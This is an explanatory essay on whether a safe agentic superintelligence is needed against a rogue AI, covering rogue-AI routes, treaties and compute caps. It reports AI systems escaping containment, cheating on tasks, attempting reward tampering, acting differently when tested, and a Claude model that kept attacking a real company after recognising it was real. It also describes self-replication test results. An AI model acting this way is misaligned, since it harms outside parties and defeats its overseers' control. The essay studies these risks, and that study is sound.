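# Whether a safe agentic superintelligence is needed to defend against a rogue AI, and the risks of building one

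## The claim and what would have to be true

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that would exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One danger researchers associate with it is a rogue AI, which acts against human interests and which no responsible party can correct or stop, whether it arose by accident or by someone's design. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and his co-authors wrote in February 2025 that "a safe agentic ASI may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system" (*Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, section 3.8.3).

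They said a rogue system could emerge if hostile actors turned a harmless question-answering AI into a dangerous agent, or if someone exploited an uncontrolled ASI as a geopolitical threat. They added that regulations and treaties can reduce these risks but not eliminate them.

The remark about defence is odd in that paper, which otherwise argues at length against superintelligent agents. Bengio and his co-authors argue that present training methods may give AI systems goals that nobody chose, including self-preservation. They propose instead to build Scientist AI, a system without goals that explains data and estimates probabilities. Section 3.8.3 discusses using it to help human researchers find out whether anyone can design a safe superintelligent agent. They mention defence to explain why anyone would want an ASI while that question is open. They give it one short paragraph, without estimating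 how likely a rogue system is or comparing an ASI with other defences.

Part of the oddity goes away because the co-authors object to building superintelligent agents before anyone knows how to make them safe, and their announcement of the paper presents Scientist AI as an intended foundation for safe superintelligence. A harder problem is that their own alternative contributes some of the danger. A user can turn a question-answering AI into an agent by asking it what to do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back the result. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, and the paper grants that people could still use the predictor as part of an agent. Even if the safe alternative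 worked completely, the risk invoked in section 3.8.3 would therefore remain.

Bengio had held a version of this view since 2023. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he wrote that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent AIs, it is not clear how they would prevent others from building rogue ones. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he agreed that AI systems could help defend against rogue AI, provided they were themselves safe and aligned (pursuing what people intend). He would not trust them alone as "a silver bullet protection".

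### The terms

In *The future of AI*, a set of slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, Bengio (2025) defines ASI as "superior to all humans". A single system would qualify if it outdid the best virologists at virology, the best programmers at finding software flaws and the best diplomats at negotiation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

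Agentic AI pursues goals by choosing and taking actions over many steps. Non-agentic AI answers questions or makes predictions, and has no goals or lasting state of its own. *AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the contrast with a software patch. An agent managing a company's servers might find a flaw, write the patch, propose to install it, check the result and try again. A non-agentic predictor, given the same patch, would only forecast what is likely to happen after installation. Agency comes in degrees. Bengio and his co-authors break it down into intelligence, goals and room to act, and say that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe.

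Bengio's example of a rogue AI is a system that people ask to fix climate change. It designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because its instructions didn't make clear what counted as harm and humans were the main obstacle to its goal. Nothing like that has happened, but smaller incidents have. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, as The Straits Times reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* (2026). Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) looks back on the incidents of those months and describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. The Hugging Face agents were not fully rogue, because they were not superintelligent and OpenAI could still contain them.

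A protective ASI is a safe agentic superintelligence whose purpose is to prevent, stop or withstand a rogue AI. For example, it might detect copies of a rogue system running on rented servers in a dozen countries, trace them all and shut them down within hours.

### Six premises

Anyone who wants to get from the paragraph in section 3.8.3 to a decision to build such a thing has to accept six premises:

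1. A rogue ASI may appear even with regulations and treaties in force.
2. Defences that use no ASI would fail against it.
3. The defender would have to be about as capable as the rogue system.
4. The defender would have to act as an agent, because advice to human defenders would not be enough.
5. People can make such a defender safe, and can do so in time.
6. Building it removes more risk than it adds.

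The case for building a safe agentic superintelligence depends on all of these conditions. For example, if rules could reliably keep a rogue ASI from appearing, there would be nothing to defend against. In *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio told CBS News that he doubts the danger will stay inside a few companies, since models can leak and others can copy the methods.

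If ordinary defences would hold, building an ASI would be an unnecessary risk. There is little evidence on whether they would. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a crisis game in which the players responded to a rogue AI with an international shutdown, unplugging the servers. This took a few months, and by then the AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed that they had lost. Because they were judging an imaginary opponent, the game shows how a shutdown could fail but not how likely it is to fail.

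A weaker defender might be enough if the defenders had more computers, or if many safe AIs outnumbered one rogue AI. Humanity could then stop short of building superintelligence. In his FAQ, Bengio accepts that a large and diverse set of safe AIs "of comparable intelligence" should help against a rogue AI. He worries more about a discovery that makes one system far more intelligent than all the others in a single jump.

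Alternatively, a non-agentic system might be able to tell human defenders what to do quickly enough for them to act, so nobody would have to build a superintelligent agent. Bengio and his co-authors already propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail, a separate system that estimates the harm of an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. But a guardrail restrains only agents whose operators install one, and people who set out to build a rogue AI would not install it.

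The defender would have to be safe, or it would be a second system that could go rogue, and probably a better-equipped one. The co-authors leave open whether a safe design is possible and whether assurances of its safety could ever be more than probabilistic. The design would also have to arrive in time, since one completed a year after the rogue system appeared would protect nobody. Even a defender that behaved perfectly could leave the world worse off if the project to build it sped up rivals, spread knowledge of how to build superintelligence, or gave its owners power over everyone else. Bengio told CBS News that after solving alignment, society would still have to keep people from using superintelligent AIs against each other.

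The claim that a protective ASI "may be necessary" is much weaker than the claim that one "should be built". It requires only that the first four premises be realistic possibilities, so a person can think each of them unlikely and still agree with it. A protective ASI could also be necessary for humanity to survive a rogue one, yet impossible to make safe. In that case, the sensible course would be to put all effort into preventing a rogue ASI from arising.

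Some arithmetic gives a feel for the gap. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it. The first four together come to 41 per cent and all six to 26 per cent. The figures are invented, but the shrinkage is real. In his FAQ Bengio offers a chain of the same type for the risk of catastrophe itself:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

A is the event that within ten years people know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford. B is the event that someone then deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and C is the event that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the event that existing defences protect us anyway. The bracketed term is the probability that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. If A, C and D each have a probability of one half and B has a probability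 of one tenth, the risk is about 14 per cent.

This does not settle the first two premises. Bengio estimated his probabilities assuming no relevant change in regulation, and D includes only defences that already exist. The case for a protective ASI depends on the risk that would remain after serious regulation and the best defences people could build without one. That risk should be smaller, but much of the dispute is about how much smaller.

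Even a small probability would matter, because an unlikely event can deserve as much worry as a likely one if it is severe enough, as Bengio and his co-authors say of losing control of AI. But the same applies to a small chance of a protective ASI going wrong, which would be just as catastrophic.

### Three jobs for a defender

Bengio and his co-authors did not say what defending humanity would involve. It includes at least three jobs, which require quite different powers.

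A protective ASI could prevent people in laboratories, governments or criminal groups from building a rogue AI in the first place. It would need to know who was assembling large amounts of computing power, judge which projects were dangerous, and have some way to halt them. This could range from reporting a project to the authorities to a pivotal act, a single decisive action such as disabling all rival projects. Human inspectors could also do some of this work. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware, which makes it feasible to verify and enforce limits on computation through the supply chain.

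Stopping a rogue AI that is already loose depends mostly on speed and reach. The defender has to find copies on computers that belong to many owners under many legal systems, and remove them faster than they spread. Threats may be useless. Deterrence works on an adversary that changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that an uncontrolled AI able to replicate and secure its own computing power is unlikely to do this. The paper proposes disciplined monitoring, the study of rogue AI on a machine cut off from all networks, and dedicated teams with resources already in position. None of these requires a superintelligence. Still, if a protective ASI has a job that only a highly capable agent could do, it is probably stopping a rogue AI that has already escaped.

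The remaining job is to reduce the weaknesses a rogue AI could attack before one appears. The FAQ says good AI could help with cybersecurity, pathogen detection, fraud tracking and monitoring false information. This work requires knowledge more than power. An AI can find a flaw and draft the repair while people decide whether to install it, and it is hard to see why such an AI would have to be an agent, let alone a superintelligent one. The work would also help defend against human attackers. Its weakness is that owners of old and neglected systems may never install the repairs.

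A reason to let an AI do one of these jobs, such as repairing the world's software in a month, is not a reason to let it do another, such as policing laboratories.

### Who stands where

The companies racing towards ASI give a related reason for building it, though this account of their case comes from an opponent, Bengio. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, he writes that they argue China must not be first to build AI that improves itself, and that each American company claims only it would deploy such AI morally. He rejects both arguments. *Super forecasting the technological singularity risks from artificial intelligence* (2023) comes closer to the idea of a protective ASI. It proposes using AI against rogue AI and forming coalitions with like-minded superintelligences.

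Bengio would research a safe agent but not yet build one. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, presents non-agentic AI as a possible first step toward safe agents, and he wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems in the meantime. *Keep the Future Human* instead calls for a ban on building superintelligence, with hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI. The two positions overlap somewhat, since *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would keep its restrictions only until experts and policymakers were confident that such systems could be safe.

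Some people doubt the threat. US President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" on 14 September 2026, according to The Straits Times. Bengio's 2023 FAQ presents a stronger sceptical case, which is that AI still lacks fundamental pieces, that superhuman systems may be decades or centuries away, and that it is a waste of time to guard against something whose form nobody yet understands. That position was easier to hold in 2023 than after the agent break-ins of 2026. Anyone who still holds it rejects the first premise and need not consider the rest.

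## How a rogue AI could arise

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio argues that once people can build a superintelligence, they can also build a rogue one. He reasons that brains are biological machines, so some machine can learn as well as a human does. A computer with that ability would soon surpass humans, because it could copy itself onto other computers and pool what the copies learned. Engineers already know how to train AI systems to pursue goals, but not how to guarantee that those goals include human well-being.

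Bengio says this shows only that someone could build a rogue AI. Whether one would arise depends on who has the motive and the means, and on what could go wrong by mistake. Section 3.8.3 of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* mentions only misuse and geopolitical threats, but the paper spends far more space on accidents, in which nobody intends harm.

### Misuse

Bengio thinks a rogue AI would arise fastest if someone with the skills and resources built one in order to kill people. He lists hatred, religious cults and psychotic episodes among the possible causes, and he and his co-authors add that some people would be glad to see more intelligent machines replace humanity. Such people are rare, and so far they have lacked the means to harm everyone. A nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise to build, and one bomb destroys a city or a region. Bengio fears that a published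 recipe for a rogue AI, together with cheap hardware, would let far more people build a much more destructive weapon.

People who wanted to create a rogue AI might not have to train a model. They could steal a capable one, find a leaked copy, or download one whose developer had published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. The model would not have to be an agent already. A predictor of the kind Bengio and his co-authors propose keeps no memory between queries, so it cannot follow a plan from one to the next. Section 3.7.5 of their paper describes a feedback loop that supplies this memory and turns the predictor into an agent.

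With M for the model, G for the goal and h for the record of everything that has happened so far, each step of this loop is

a_t = M(G, h_t)

h_{t+1} = h_t + (a_t, o_t)

Here a_t is the action the model recommends at step t, and o_t is what happens when a person or a program carries it out. Suppose the goal is to sell a used car for a good price. The model recommends an advert, and a program posts it, adds the replies to the record, and queries the model again for what to do given those replies. M is the same at every step. It becomes an agent through the combination of the record, which can be a text file, and a program that keeps querying it.

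Training M is much more expensive than converting it. Bengio wrote in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024) that training such a model would take tens of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs. Once trained, he wrote, the model could do the work of hundreds of thousands of people in parallel, so the equivalent of one worker would need only a small fraction of those chips. The conversion involves no training and mainly requires running the model many times.

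People have already turned weaker language models into goal-driven systems, using programs such as Auto-GPT, which Bengio pointed to in 2023. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives a rough measure of how much such programs can add. The institute compared agents on a set of software engineering problems. Some used only a basic scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and break up tasks, while others used the best scaffold that outside developers had built. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent, though the gap has since narrowed.

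Nobody has tried the conversion on a superintelligent predictor. Running one might be expensive, and small errors could add up over a long plan, so the agent might be slow or unreliable at first. But its makers could keep improving the program without retraining the model.

The best-documented case of hostile people using AI in this way is an espionage campaign from 2025. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

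Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. According to its shorter account, people chose the targets and then made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack. For example, they approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in and decided what data to take.

Claude Code was already an agent, so the group did not have to turn a question-answering system into one. But the software they built around it did the job of the loop described above by keeping track of each attack, combining results from many sessions and setting the next task. Most of the other tools were standard open-source ones, and the group's development work was mainly connecting them. This supports the claim that making an agent takes little work once a capable model exists.

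The campaign was still far from a rogue ASI. Human operators directed it throughout. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic could also end the group's access, and it banned the accounts as it found them over about ten days. This account comes from Anthropic, which can see only how people use its own models.

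Anthropic could ban the attackers because they were using a model on its computers. It could not ban a group running its own copy of the weights. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open model's training to refuse harmful requests, that users can switch off any separate monitoring, and that the developer can't fix weaknesses after release. It saw early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, but it does not yet know how well this works in practice.

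To block this route, developers would have to protect the weights of their most capable models from theft and not publish them. Bengio and his co-authors also want guardrails, security around the use of Scientist AI, and laws against misuse, though a thief could remove the guardrails. Secrecy would also help only for a limited time, since outside estimates put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

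A hostile group might keep control of its agent, as the espionage group did. This would make little difference to everyone else, because the only people able to stop the agent would not want to.

### An ASI as a geopolitical threat

Bengio and his co-authors mention this route in a single clause and do not say who would exploit an uncontrolled ASI, or how. That clause can be read in at least three ways.

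A rogue AI could arise from blackmail. A government that can contain a system but could not control it once released might threaten to release it unless its rivals give way. The government would need a working ASI, secure containment and rivals who take the threat seriously. Rivals would be hard to convince, because the released system would also endanger the government that released it. But governments have run such risks before. Bengio and his co-authors cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union went to the brink of nuclear war for a strategic advantage. Rivals might treat the threat as a bluff, or deter the release with threats of their own, but neither response would protect anyone if the containment failed during the bargaining.

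The clause could also describe a government that shelters a rogue system because it is harming the government's enemies. This requires much less of the government, which need not have built or understood the system. It only has to leave the data centres running and refuse to help other countries shut them down. On this reading the rogue AI already exists, so the route explains why nobody stops it, and its origin must lie in misuse or accident. The best hope of ending the shelter would be to convince the government that it is in danger too. Bengio similarly argued in 2023 that opposing countries could agree on a treaty because a rogue AI may threaten all of humanity.

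The remaining possibility is that a government deploys an ASI too early because it fears that a rival will do so first. This fits the word "exploited" less well than blackmail or shelter does, but it is the most plausible of the three because it requires only a capable model and a military reason to hurry. Nobody has to want an uncontrolled system. Bengio also described this possibility in his 2024 paper, where he warned that pressure from an arms race could lead to carelessness, and that totalitarian regimes might let a rogue ASI emerge because they are bad at correcting their own mistakes. He added that racing to beat an adversary could greatly increase the risk of a rogue AI. The obvious remedy is an agreement to slow down together, but each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping to it.

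No ASI exists, so all three readings are speculation about how governments would behave. They matter for the case for a protective ASI because governments control their own territory and can openly refuse to cooperate, which makes them harder to stop than criminal groups.

### Accident

A rogue AI could arise by accident if developers who mean no harm train a capable agent, give it a goal and lose control of it. Bengio and his co-authors distinguish several ways the goal could be wrong.

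Developers may specify an AI's goal badly. In Bengio's military example, commanders tell an AI to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure. The AI works out that more data and experience would help, treats the enemy's people as obstacles and does things the commanders never intended. Even if developers state the goal perfectly, the AI may learn a different one that happened to produce the same behaviour in training. An agent trained to resolve customer complaints might learn to make complaints disappear, and the difference would show only when someone gave it permission to delete records.

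An AI could also take control of the mechanism that rewards it, which researchers call reward tampering. Bengio compares this to addiction, in which an animal finds a way to trigger its sense of pleasure and neglects what pleasure evolved to encourage. Such an AI would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because that would end its rewards. *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* notes that a leading developer had already observed one model making unsuccessful attempts at reward tampering.

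Testing may not catch such an agent. If it were still weaker than the people supervising it, its best strategy would be to behave well until it could escape. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its tests for models reasoning about doing badly on purpose. It found none, although a few times, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The institute acknowledges that the monitor could miss a model that did not write down its reasoning.

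A wrong goal is dangerous only if the AI can act on it after people try to stop it. To survive outside its developer's computers, an AI would have to obtain a copy of its own weights, get money or computing power, install itself on new machines and stay there. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench to test these abilities. The tasks include passing the identity checks that banks use and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

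The rise is steep, but a 60 per cent success rate on separate tasks doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance of escape, because an AI would have to complete the stages one after another. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages, it would get through all of them about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). Even that figure may be too high for the models of 2025, which did best at getting money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access, and would also have had to avoid detection.

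The tasks were simplified, and the institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. When the UK government (2025) announced the report, it stressed that the tests were controlled. The institute had not seen any models spontaneously try to replicate themselves. The tests therefore measure an ability that a rogue AI would need, but they provide no evidence that any model had a goal that would lead it to use that ability.

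These results exclude all models released in 2026, so they probably understate what current systems can do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) has since reported that open-weight models can copy themselves to another machine in a test setting when instructed to.

An AI can cause harm outside a test without copying itself anywhere. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which the model had attacked real targets.

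In each test, Anthropic had asked Claude to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. It told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests, they did have access. The three models involved behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

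- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company's system was real. It did not stop in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose passwords the model then used to go further. Early on, its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that everything around it was simulated.
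- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which is a low rate, but AI companies run a great many tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed it because its first search overlooked a set of test records. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

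None of these models was close to being a rogue ASI. They used basic attacks, such as guessing weak passwords, and kept working on the task Anthropic had set them. Anthropic found no sign in the first three incidents that a model had pursued a goal of its own, tried to escape or copied itself elsewhere. Anthropic could still end the tests at any time. But the boundary meant to keep the tests from hurting anyone failed, and Anthropic did not notice for months. It had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither of them had noticed.

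### Are these engineering failures?

Anthropic thinks its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and settings in which a test runs. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment, but Anthropic says someone had left the environment open. If Anthropic is right, the remedies are ordinary: checking every connection before a test begins, watching the logs while it runs and telling the model which systems are off limits. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

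A sceptic can add that few incidents have been disclosed. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on AI, points out that two disclosures in nine days do not make an industry pattern, though it accepts that the risk is no longer hypothetical. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no evidence in an initial scan of its own tests that agents had hacked anyone outside them. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's first scan missed an incident.

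The engineering account explains how the models reached the internet, but it is less convincing about what they did there. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising a real company, and in two of the four runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic says the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. Only the most recent model stopped. This would be encouraging if it were part of a trend, but Anthropic warns against inferring one from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

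Calling something an engineering failure does not make it less dangerous, and a badly specified goal is an engineering failure too. Anthropic's models did harm without any goal of their own, because they had a task and a false belief about where they were. A much more capable system with the same task and false belief could do much more harm before anyone noticed. The engineering view is reassuring only if engineers can find and fix such mistakes while the systems are still weak enough to stop. Engineers did so in this case, but they might not get a second attempt with an ASI.

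Some sceptics reject this whole account of how a rogue AI could arise. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion, replying to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence, argues that intelligence is not a single quantity on which machines could overtake people. It adds that computers have long written and improved programs, and that nearly every real process of improvement levels off. The essay also dismisses the idea that AI systems will develop goals independent of human direction, and recommends the kind of standards and testing that governments have applied to aviation and nuclear energy.

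The argument that AI will level off is reasonable, but it doesn't show at what level, and an AI that stopped improving well above human ability could still be dangerous. If the essay is right about goals, the risk from an AI that tries to preserve itself is much smaller. Bad instructions would still be a risk, and so would misuse, because there a person supplies the goal. The author accepts that people could use AI to design deadly viruses, but replies that the same AI could help develop vaccines. That reply addresses whether defence can keep up, but someone could still attack.

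Outside inspection could make accidents less likely. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers can now examine Anthropic's internal systems much as its own staff do. They may catch a misconfigured test or a badly behaved model before it does damage. But they can inspect only organizations that give them access, and a group running a stolen model would not agree to that.

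## How much risk regulation and treaties would leave

METR can inspect Anthropic's systems because Anthropic agreed to it. A law could make such inspections compulsory, and a treaty could extend them to every country that signed. The residual risk is the probability that a rogue AI appears even with regulations and treaties in force.

Rules have to work before a rogue ASI exists, so they target what people need to build one: many chips, the weights of a capable model, skilled developers and a government that allows the work.

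### Four controls and how people could evade them

Chips are the easiest of these to control, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and only a few companies make them. A government could make manufacturers register every chip. It could then track each chip through resale and require the owners of large clusters to report what they run. A hidden data centre would escape these controls, especially if its owners bought their chips before registration began.

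A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Chinese companies can rent time on advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to stop this by requiring licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The department exempted companies headquartered in the United States.

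Developers can also secure their models' weights by keeping them on a few closely watched machines, limiting who has access and slowing any large transfer out. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. A thief has to succeed only once, and the stolen copy needs no training run that an inspector might notice. Some models cannot be reliably recalled once they have been widely copied, as British MPs heard in an inquiry described in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

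Licensing is aimed mainly at accidents, since people who wanted to build a rogue AI would not apply for a licence. The same inquiry heard that developers now apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. A regulator could instead forbid companies to train or release a powerful model until they had shown evidence that it was safe and let auditors check. However, a regulator can't license every student with a laptop, so it has to exempt small projects, and size is usually measured by the computation used in training. If someone finds a training method that needs less computation, a dangerous project could be small enough to need no licence.

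An international ban with inspections would deal with developers who move to a country with weaker laws. Its inspectors could also look for hidden data centres that a national regulator might miss or be helping to hide. But inspectors can't force a state to comply. If a government turned them away or withdrew from the treaty, the remaining members would know about the danger but would not have removed it.

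### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that ASI could wipe out humanity, has written a full draft of such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building ASI, possibly for decades.

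They define ASI as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training whether a model will be that capable, so they limit computation instead. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
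- Training below 10²² FLOP needs no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

The 10²⁴ limit is strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much computation to train DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because they expect models trained with the same amount of computation to become more capable, and because nobody knows what level is dangerous.

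To make the limits enforceable, they would ban clusters more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, move it to a declared site and list it in a register. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

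The chip limit is low enough to make cheating slow. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed, the largest unmonitored cluster would take

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week,

to reach the level at which training needs approval. It would take a hundred times as long, about two years, to reach the level at which training is forbidden.

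That margin would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years it would have fallen by a factor of 27, and the same cluster could do the two-year job in about 27 days. A single advance can also cause a large drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

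They therefore want to ban research into better ways of training general AI, although they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews, intelligence gathering and rewards for whistleblowers. The ban is probably the weakest part of the scheme, because a new algorithm can fit on a few pages and is harder to detect than a data centre, whose power supply a satellite might spot.

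The United States and China would monitor each other using satellites, electricity records and inspectors with continuing access to the chips, so neither would have to trust the other or an international agency. But the two governments also make up the council that approves short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. The council acts only by consensus, so either government could apparently block an inspection of itself. The other could still use its own intelligence agencies and treat the refusal as a bad sign.

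Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a project by other means, possibly including sabotage. Countries outside the treaty would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition could suppress any remaining projects, but they say it is hard to predict how well the measures would work. The two main threats they name are countries outside the treaty and secret state-backed projects in member countries.

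The treaty would also do little about models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit and published the weights of many of them. The treaty would restrict further training of these models, but people could still run them. If someone had trained a superhuman predictor before the treaty took effect, the limits on training would not stop people from turning it into an agent.

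Scher and colleagues accept that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. This would be more invasive, which is one reason they want to stop early. In November 2025 they thought their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but each more capable model trained since then makes that less likely to be true.

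### What arms control has achieved

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union, which helped to draft it, signed it and then expanded its germ-weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, many of them at Biopreparat, a civilian front organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a violation, but they learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

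Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have gone better. In 1963 US President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 parties, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. India, Pakistan and Israel built their weapons without signing it, and North Korea signed but later withdrew.

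Inspectors can still miss secret work. Iraq, an NPT member, ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. They learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Foreign intelligence agencies knew about most of the other countries' programmes well before the first bomb, but governments still failed to stop them.

Treaties have worked best on large objects that inspectors can count. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear forces, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years to check the cuts. AI chips are somewhat like missiles in this respect, because they are hard to make and sit in big buildings. But a treaty on AI would also have to control weights and algorithms, which are more like germs because a small team can copy and hide them.

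Scher and colleagues point out that precedents show governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work on AI. Even if they worked as well as they have before, that might not be enough for ASI, because the world might not survive one rogue ASI the way it has survived North Korea's bomb.

On the other hand, the Soviet Union cheated to develop a weapon it thought it could use. Governments have less reason to cheat by building an ASI that would endanger them too, as long as their leaders believe the danger is real.

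### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that 20 governments and companies are capable of starting a secret ASI project, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of starting one in any year. Suppose also that inspectors and intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of such projects in time. These figures are invented. The chance that a given actor starts a project in a given year and escapes detection is then 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Over ten years there are 20 × 10 = 200 opportunities, so the chance of at least one undetected project is

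1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about 33 per cent. If detection improves to 99 per cent, this falls to about 4 per cent. With no detection at all it would be 98 per cent, so even the imperfect treaty prevents a lot.

The result depends heavily on how long the treaty has to last and how many actors are capable of breaking it:

| Capable actors | Years | 90% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
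| 20 | 3 | 11% | 1% |
| 20 | 10 | 33% | 4% |
| 20 | 30 | 70% | 11% |
| 100 | 10 | 86% | 18% |

Cheaper training would push the world towards the bottom row, because more groups could afford a project. It would probably make detection harder too, since smaller projects are easier to hide.

The calculation assumes that every actor decides independently and that each project has a separate chance of escaping notice. Neither assumption is likely to be true. A rumour that one government was cheating could lead others to start their own projects. Detection could also fail for every project at once, for example if somebody published a training method that inspectors could not detect.

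The 90 per cent could mean a nine-in-ten chance that the inspectors' methods catch every project and a one-in-ten chance that they catch none. The chance of at least one undetected project in ten years would then fall from 33 to about 10 per cent. But if the methods caught none, there would be about four undetected projects at once, all hurrying. The average number of undetected projects is the same under either reading.

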